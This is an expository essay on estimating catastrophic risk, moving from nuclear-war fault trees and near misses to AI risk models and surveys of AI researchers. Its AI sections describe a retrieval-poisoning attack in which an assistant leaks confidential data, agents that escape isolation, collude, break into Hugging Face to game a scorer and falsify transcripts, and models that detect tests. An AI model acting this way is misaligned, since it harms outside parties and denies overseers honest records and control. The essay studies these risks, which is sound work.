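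The first two steps use historical counts, though very small ones. The third relies on what participants thought at the time, and they disagreed widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's estimate, but it does not show what the right estimate would be.

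Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out crises over Berlin, Ukraine or anywhere else. But it is sure to be a lower bound only if the numbers for the included route are not too high. Using Bundy's 1% for the third step would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year. Beard and colleagues also object that Hellman openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. The estimate is hard to interpret because it is deliberately cautious in some places and speculative in others.

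In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Hellman dropped the separate steps and argued for a risk of about 1% a year from all causes. At 10% a year, the world would have been extraordinarily lucky to avoid nuclear war for the 66 years since 1955. He thought 0.1% was too low because, at one major crisis every 66 years, a thousand years would bring about 15 crises, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. This argument against 0.1% again depends on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. Such crises produce a risk of 0.1% a year only if each has about a 1 in 15 chance of ending in nuclear war. With Bundy's 1 in 100, they produce a risk of only 0.015% a year.

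Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during it to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1% to 17%. At 17%, the world would have had a 58% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next three years, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence against his estimate.

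### False alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a proper fault tree for a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches missiles in retaliation.

They based the tree on American procedures. When a satellite or radar reports a possible missile, officers hold a first conference to check it. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report, the officers call a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence in the threat, they brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. For an inadvertent war to start in a calm period, therefore, a serious false alarm must occur, officers must take it to the president, and the president must decide to launch.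 The tree has separate branches for calm periods, for crises, and for alarms caused by a terrorist's nuclear bomb.

A crisis is a common cause of failure because it weakens several of these safeguards at once. The American command gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to war, so a single faulty sensor could produce such a warning. Barrett and colleagues therefore assumed that, in a crisis, even a first-level alarm could reach the president if officers did not resolve it in time.

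| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level alarms, per country | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The crisis of 1962 |
| Average time to resolve a first-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
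| Chance that leaders launch, in calm periods | 1 in 3 on average | One case, with no launch |
| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

At the average of these rates, the two countries would have about 17 first-level alarms between them in a three-week crisis. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is *e*^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If *y* is 3.5 minutes and Russian leaders have 16 minutes, as they might for a missile launched from the United States, the chance is about 1%. If the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast, they have almost no time, and the chance is close to 100%.

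The last two rows come from a standard formula for events that have never happened. If every probability seems equally likely beforehand and the event has failed to occur in *n* cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. There was no launch, so *n* is 1 and the estimate is 1 in 3.

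They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The average probability of inadvertent war was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Terrorist attacks added very little to the probability.

The model is consistent with history, but this is a weak test. If the warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, as Barrett and colleagues assumed, then 37 years without an inadvertent war are compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly risk up to 8%. Their median estimate is also close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, which they note. But Hellman's estimate covered nuclear war from every cause, and they took the frequency of crises from him, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

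It's hard to believe that a leader in peacetime would start a nuclear war in response to one in three false alarms. Barrett and colleagues say that the formula is better at giving a range than a best estimate, and that its shortcomings are most obvious here. The tree is far more detailed than Hellman's chain, but much of its answer still comes from a prior applied to one case or none.

### What a near miss shows

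Both models are attempts to learn from near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but did not. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo argues that analysts should study what might easily have happened as well as what did, which he calls counterfactual analysis. Beard and colleagues illustrate this with asteroids of a size that has a 0.004 probability of striking the Earth in any given year. There is a 67% chance that none will strike in a century, in which case an analyst who counted only strikes would estimate the risk at zero.

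Near misses can help estimate the rate of rare events. Suppose asteroids hit the Earth at an average rate of 0.004 per year. A circle around the Earth with ten times its radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's cross-section, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids should pass through the circle for every one that hits. Astronomers would therefore expect to count about 40 in a century. Dividing 40 by 100 for the area and by 100 for the years recovers the annual rate of 0.004.

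Hellman makes a similar case with the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Then a tyre burst on take-off and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Anyone who looked at the record of burst tyres and punctured tanks could have seen the danger before the fire and crash.

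Analysts can use geometry to calculate what share of close asteroid passes should be hits, and engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire on Concorde. Nobody has anything comparable for nuclear crises. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American depth charges reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the torpedo could have been used, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire. This is a guess, and it might have been very different if two other officers had been involved.

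People also disagree about what a near miss is evidence of. Hellman likens each year of deterrence to a coin toss, and a near miss to a coin that teeters on its edge before landing safely, which suggests that the odds are worse than the unbroken run of safe results implies. A near miss could equally be evidence that the safeguards worked, since somebody stopped the launch. The model by Barrett and colleagues includes both effects. More false alarms mean more chances for a war to start, but each alarm that officers stop lowers the estimated chance that the next one will reach the president.

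A simplified version of their calculation shows how far these effects cancel. Suppose that *n* similar false alarms have occurred in *T* years and none has led to war. The alarm rate is *n*/*T*, the estimated chance that an alarm leads to war is 1/(*n* + 2), and the yearly risk is the product,

*n* ÷ (*T* × (*n* + 2)).

Two alarms in 37 years give an estimated 1.4% annual probability of nuclear war, 20 alarms give 2.5%, and 200 give 2.7%. After the first few, additional such near misses barely change the estimate.

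How far each near miss went matters more. An alarm that officers dismissed at the first check, with two more to come, is mostly evidence that the first check works. The submarine incident is more worrying because, if the account is accurate, the last safeguard was one officer's persuasiveness. A near miss can also reveal a route to war that nobody had included in the tree. Operators have mistaken signals from a faulty computer chip and a training tape for signs of an attack. Fixing such a fault may lower the risk, but its discovery suggests that the tree is still missing other routes.

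The record is also incomplete. The North American warning command has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that secrecy biases any list of close calls. He thinks a better list could help set a lower bound on the risk but not give a precise estimate. However, the list itself only sets a lower bound on the number of close calls, and a bound on the risk of war also requires an estimate of the chance that a close call leads to war.

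### Why nuclear war is harder to assess than a reactor

Following a proposal by Hellman, Congress commissioned a study of whether risk analysis could handle these problems. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), contains no estimate of its own. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, that the possible routes to war are numerous and interdependent, and that different methods suit different purposes. It listed seven kinds of route, including deliberate preventive attack, escalation, unauthorised launch and a third party drawing others in. Hellman's original chain covers one form of escalation, and Barrett and colleagues mainly cover wars that begin with mistaken information.

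The committee doubted that an overall probability would be much use to policymakers. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how reliably a border detector finds radioactive material or which nuclear facilities to inspect most often. It also suggested that relative risks may be more useful than absolute ones and easier to explain. Lewis and colleagues had given similar advice about reactors 45 years earlier. A second phase, which the National Academies released in abbreviated form, examined the methods and assumptions behind American nuclear strategy.

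Reactors are easier to assess partly because engineers have data on their components: many plants use similar pumps and valves, and staff can test them repeatedly without risking a meltdown. Nobody can repeatedly test how a president would respond to believing that missiles are on their way. War games offer some evidence, but the players know that nobody will die. Hellman adds that a pump can usually be classed as working or failed, whereas crises vary in severity, and it is often unclear which of two was more dangerous.

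Engineers also know how a reactor is built, but Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian warning systems work much like American ones, and they took alarm rates from records that were already three decades old.

Finally, nuclear war involves adversaries, which a reactor does not have. A rival government may respond to a new safeguard by looking for a way around it, whereas a valve does not change its behaviour when an engineer installs a second one. A terrorist group might deliberately wait for a crisis before setting off a bomb, so that two events the model treats as independent would happen together.

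These differences affect even relative results. Barrett and colleagues calculated how the risk would change if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to resolve an alarm. The median risk fell by two-thirds, or by nine-tenths on the assumption that leaders would never launch in calm times. The finding that risk falls is more secure than either figure, because more time helps under both assumptions. But Barrett and colleagues warn that one country might exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range, a risk their model does not include.

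## Engineering risk assessment applied to advanced AI

Engineers build advanced AI and can test it before release, as they can with a reactor, but a capable system might look for ways around a safeguard, as a rival government might. Researchers have assessed its risks much as they assessed those of nuclear war, first with a short chain of steps and later with models closer to a full probabilistic risk assessment.

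### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which considers a single route to catastrophe. People build AI systems that make plans, the systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a flawed objective might try to gain money, computing resources or influence over people. Carlsmith split this route into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

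| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands the value of power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
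| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because training AI systems not to misbehave where people can see it might help a great deal. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the loss of all human control.

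In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to above 10%. He left the six original figures in place, so readers cannot tell which premises he had reconsidered. Doubling the third figure to 80% would be enough to produce the increase. Treating the first two premises as certain would also bring the total to about 10%, and doing so looks far more reasonable now that companies run large numbers of planning agents than it did in 2021.

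Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for every premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The total also leaves out power-seeking that did not fit the premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two, and cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

Critics of such chains say that the number of premises can determine the answer. People rarely feel sure enough about the distant future to give any claim 95%. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 51% from three premises, 26% from six and 11% from ten. At 60% each, six premises give under 5%. An author can therefore make a catastrophe look unlikely just by describing it in more detail.

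Carlsmith replied that a short argument can hide steps that a long one makes visible. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he doubted that this had removed much bias, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be a better test.

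Steps can also share a cause, as critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* pointed out about safeguards. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if it is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, but the steps are otherwise independent. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. Learning that the first step had happened would raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so it is correct in principle to multiply them, but he warned that people may not adjust the later probabilities enough when they only imagine that the earlier premises are true.

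### Starting from reference classes

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, took the opposite approach and asked how often comparable events had turned out badly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) He wanted a prior that people could then adjust in light of arguments like Carlsmith's. The table shows the results for extinction over fifty years.

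| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
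| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within one class, the average depends on how it is calculated. For newly dominant species, the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest values, is 0.5% instead of 6.7%.

No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions comes from a formula much like the one Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms. With *n* inventions and no extinctions, the average estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven threatening inventions give about 6%, and 81 give 0.6%. The result depends on which inventions seem threatening and on whether all explosives, for example, count as one invention. Freitas-Groff admits that the definition is subjective.

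Each of the other classes has its own weakness. Humans wiped out many large animals, but the biological causes of those extinctions may have no parallel in AI. The data on asteroids are better, but asteroids do not pursue goals. Faulty cars and contaminated meat have little in common with a system that plans.

Combining the classes in different ways gave a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of humanity's present resources AI would come to control, using comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. These estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Existential risk includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it should fall between the two sets of figures. Carlsmith's estimate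 of 5% does, but almost any figure between 1% and 20% would too, so the agreement is only weak support.

Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing classes that suit its case. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. This is a fair defence of reference classes as a starting point, since someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 has to explain why advanced AI is more like an asteroid than a new species.

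### Risk models since 2025

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method intended to help developers decide which part of a system to fix. Neither reference classes nor a chain of premises would help with that decision.

Fault trees do not transfer directly to advanced AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators and circuit breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts of that kind. Developers also keep changing the system, and it may fail in ways they never listed. Tests cannot make up for this, because they set only a lower bound on what the system can do. A test can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but if testers find none, they may have failed to bring it out.

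The adapted method starts from the system's characteristics, including its abilities, specialised knowledge and access to tools and networks. For each one, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. They then trace pathways forwards from characteristics to harms and backwards from harms to characteristics, much as Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. For example, an attacker might plant a document containing hidden instructions in the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker.

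Wisakanto and colleagues also consider harm that AI systems cause by succeeding. A system that is good at planning can do damage by carrying out a harmful plan well, whereas a valve is dangerous when it fails. The researchers expect the largest harms to come from this kind of competence, which is harder to test for than ordinary errors.

Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The method estimates absolute risk, but it relies on the assessors' judgement where data are missing. The range of uncertainty also widens quickly when a scenario has several steps. If each of four steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring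 "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the pathways from hazard to harm without quantifying them. The paper covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen and the consequence is mass death. Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it involves one AI system or several, and whether its causes form a simple sequence or feed back on one another. Developers can use this analysis to choose safeguards, such as customer checks against deliberate misuse, but not to calculate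 how much a safeguard would reduce the risk.

Others have proposed ways to quantify pathways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these and draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the remaining obstacles. In the first, analysts multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by their probability of success and the damage they would cause. They start with historical data on attacks without AI, and experts then estimate how much AI changes each number, using scores on hacking tests as a guide. A simulation then produces a range for expected yearly damage. The second is a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold for a response, such as a pause in deployment.

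Both approaches have more data to work with in cybersecurity than they would elsewhere, but the data are still poor. Incident records seldom show what AI contributed to an attack. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too. Adding detail can make a model less reliable, because going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45.

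Modellers cannot include every scenario, so many estimates are effectively lower bounds on the total risk. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. A lower bound may still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, because two models may give different estimates of the damage and still show that the same safeguard prevents more of it.

Researchers also cannot check the risk models against catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the models. In one kind of trial, novice hackers attempt a task with help from an AI model, and researchers compare their improvement with what the risk model predicted. This is a sensible way to test a risk model of cyberattacks, but loss of control has no comparable historical cases, and it is less clear what a trial would measure.

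Few experts understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, so some modellers have tried using AI systems in their place. The systems' estimates sometimes closely match those of human experts. But the method is circular, since a system would be helping to assess the danger of systems like itself, and a more capable one might bias its answers.

### AI incidents as near misses

Real incidents are another source of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn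 how the automated scorer worked so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Carlsmith had described this kind of event in advance, using the term "warning shots" for cases in which fairly weak systems break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access or manipulate the way people reward them. The break-in supports his third premise, because it shows that a leading developer had not reliably trained such behaviour out of its agents. It supports the fifth much less, because the damage was far below a trillion dollars and the investigators traced the agents' behaviour to the narrow aim of getting a better score, which is very different from seeking lasting power over people.

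As with false alarms of nuclear attack, it matters how far the event went and what stopped it. The isolation failed, and nobody at OpenAI noticed in time to intervene. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to many agents' runs ending and to a lack of results that helped with the scoring. If that is right, the attack faded mostly because of circumstances, which makes it more worrying than one that a monitor catches at the first check.

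The break-in also shows how failures can share a cause. During its main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Many were copies of the same models, so a developer who assigns one copy to supervise another cannot assume the two will fail independently.

Counting past incidents gives only a weak upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs two of the three investigators, has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. None became a catastrophe. If these were 44 independent trials of the same process, the 3/*n* rule from the dispute over laboratory infections would put the chance of catastrophe at most at about 7% per incident.

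Recorded break-ins by AI agents are not repeated trials of the same process. They vary in severity, the list includes only those that somebody noticed, and next year's agents will be more capable than this year's. Astronomers can estimate how many close asteroid passes to expect for every impact, but nobody knows how many break-ins by AI agents to expect for every disaster, or whether that ratio is even roughly constant.

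Future incidents may be even harder to interpret. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Carlsmith had already pointed out that a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so visible incidents might become rarer even if the danger grows. Developers might also train away the behaviour they saw without removing its cause, or carry on despite the warning because their competitors do. But he also noted that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and thought similar reactions to AI failures could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

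### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, people who test them for dangerous behaviour increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. If it mentioned in 900 of those tests that it might be in a test, a cautious assessor might rely only on the other 100, which would raise the limit to 3%. Even that limit could be too low, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. But if the model would have behaved equally well without suspecting a test, all 1,000 results count. The number of tests in which a model mentions this suspicion therefore shows how much of the evidence is open to doubt, but assessors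 need other evidence to decide how much of it to discard.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the same concern and welcomed a move towards more realistic tests. But realistic tests can be risky. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents attacked a real company during a test.

Agents can also interfere with the records that assessors use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But such transcripts could also mislead a human investigator who relies on them.

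### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

AI companies hold much of the most important evidence and do not publish all of it. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out how fast its models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

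The pace of AI progress matters because a risk assessment describes a system at one moment. If models start improving twice as fast, yearly assessments become as outdated as assessments every two years were before. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from a warning shot before more capable systems arrive.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up too. The second reason deserves some weight, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but Anthropic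 also has a commercial interest in secrecy.

Earlier reviews show why access is important. METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR later compared the public version of an August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated how fast progress was accelerating. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this, so in Ord and colleagues' formula they have to allow for a larger chance of argument failure than someone who has seen the data.

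One compromise is to publish the general findings of a risk model and share its sensitive parts only with trusted technical bodies. Jackson and colleagues report support for this approach, and workshop participants also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that airlines can report problems without going directly to their regulator. For serious incidents, METR wants outside experts to lead or review the investigation and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The three people who investigated the July break-in had a total of six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on one week of events and did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

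## Expert surveys: ice sheets, pandemics and AI

Risk modellers fill gaps in their data with judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. It works best where the experts eventually find out whether they were right, so it is hard to apply to catastrophes that have never happened.

Asking many people helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. If 100 experts are each wrong by about 10 percentage points in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by about one point. But if they have all read the same papers and are all five points too high, their average will also be five points too high. Adding more experts who share that bias won't reduce it, just as adding more safeguards won't protect against a failure that disables them all. Beard and colleagues point out that independent judgements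 are hard to get in this field, because people often fill in surveys at conferences and many of the experts know one another.

### Weighting experts and letting them revise

Because some experts are better judges than others, Roger Cooke's "classical" method weights experts' answers by how well they do on test questions. The organiser first asks questions from the experts' own field to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts do not. The experts reply with ranges, such as one that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The organiser scores these replies, then averages the experts' answers to the real question using weights based on the scores.

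The score depends mainly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth on nine of ten questions is well calibrated. If they contain it on only four of the ten, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. Experts could include the truth every time by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. Suppose two experts answer the real question with 20% and 60%, and their scores give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined answer is 24%, whereas a simple average would be 40%.

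According to Beard and colleagues, multiple studies have found that Cooke's weighting gives more accurate predictions than a simple average. The Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, also got its best forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records. But even its "superforecasters" did much worse on events more than a year away. All this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, and nobody knows whether people who do well on those also judge unprecedented events well.

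The Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to improve the judgements themselves. After each round of anonymous answers, a facilitator circulates a summary with the experts' reasons and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it before the next round. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. But participants may move towards the middle merely to be agreeable, so their eventual agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

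In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts look into the question, then discuss their differences and defend their estimates to one another directly. Each then submits a final estimate anonymously, and the organiser combines the estimates rather than seeking consensus. Open discussion lets experts challenge a bad argument immediately, which they can't do with an anonymous summary. But it can also polarise the group, particularly when the question divides people by politics or discipline.

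### Ice sheets and pandemics

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used structured elicitation to estimate how far melting ice sheets might raise the sea level. The subject suits the method well because scientists measure ice sheets regularly. Organisers can write test questions with known answers, and can later check each expert's forecasts against new measurements.

Bamber and Aspinall also asked some of their experts the same question again two years later, without letting them see their first answers. Beard and colleagues discuss consistency between the two answers as another possible basis for weighting experts, on the theory that an expert whose answers change a lot is probably guessing. But they also recognise that an expert who doubles an estimate after two years may have guessed both times or may have learned from new data, so giving more weight to consistent answers could penalise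 experts for updating their estimates.

Even in this favourable case, the experts were "exceedingly uncertain" about a central question, whether the recent loss of ice was a lasting trend or natural variation. Elicitation measured their uncertainty but could not remove it. Beard and colleagues consider this a good reason to use the method for existential risk, where people tend to sound more confident than they should.

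David Manheim had a much harder time when he interviewed experts in infectious disease. When he asked how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. Then he asked what properties such a disease would need. After this, most gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still called the event impossible, but now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop such a pandemic in time.

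The experts would not let Manheim quote them because they thought that even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. If this fear is common, published opinions come disproportionately from people who don't share it. Manheim obtained estimates from people who had at first rejected the question, but he did so by arguing with them, and some of their eventual agreement may reflect his arguments. An organiser could measure this effect by giving the arguments to a randomly chosen half of the experts.

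### Surveys of AI researchers

Most surveys about the dangers of AI have polled many researchers once, without weighting their answers or having them discuss the questions. They report the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group paid participants and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply.

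Every respondent received a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
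|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet respondents asked about losing control gave a higher median than those asked about AI advances as a whole. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The general question covers more kinds of bad outcome and assumes that very capable AI exists, but its mean answer was 9%, compared with 16% for the direct question without a mechanism or deadline.

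Wording has affected forecasts of dates even more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey also asked some people when a given probability would be reached and others how probable the outcome was by a given year. For all tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

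AI Impacts gathered answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis after the group removed people invited by mistake. The report also states that the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%.

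The doubled median overstates the change. Across the three direct questions, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so when opinion is almost evenly split between the two, a shift of a few percent of respondents can double the median. The spread of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a survey from the same month, apparently this one, in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

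These answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and opinion may have changed since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

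### Who answers

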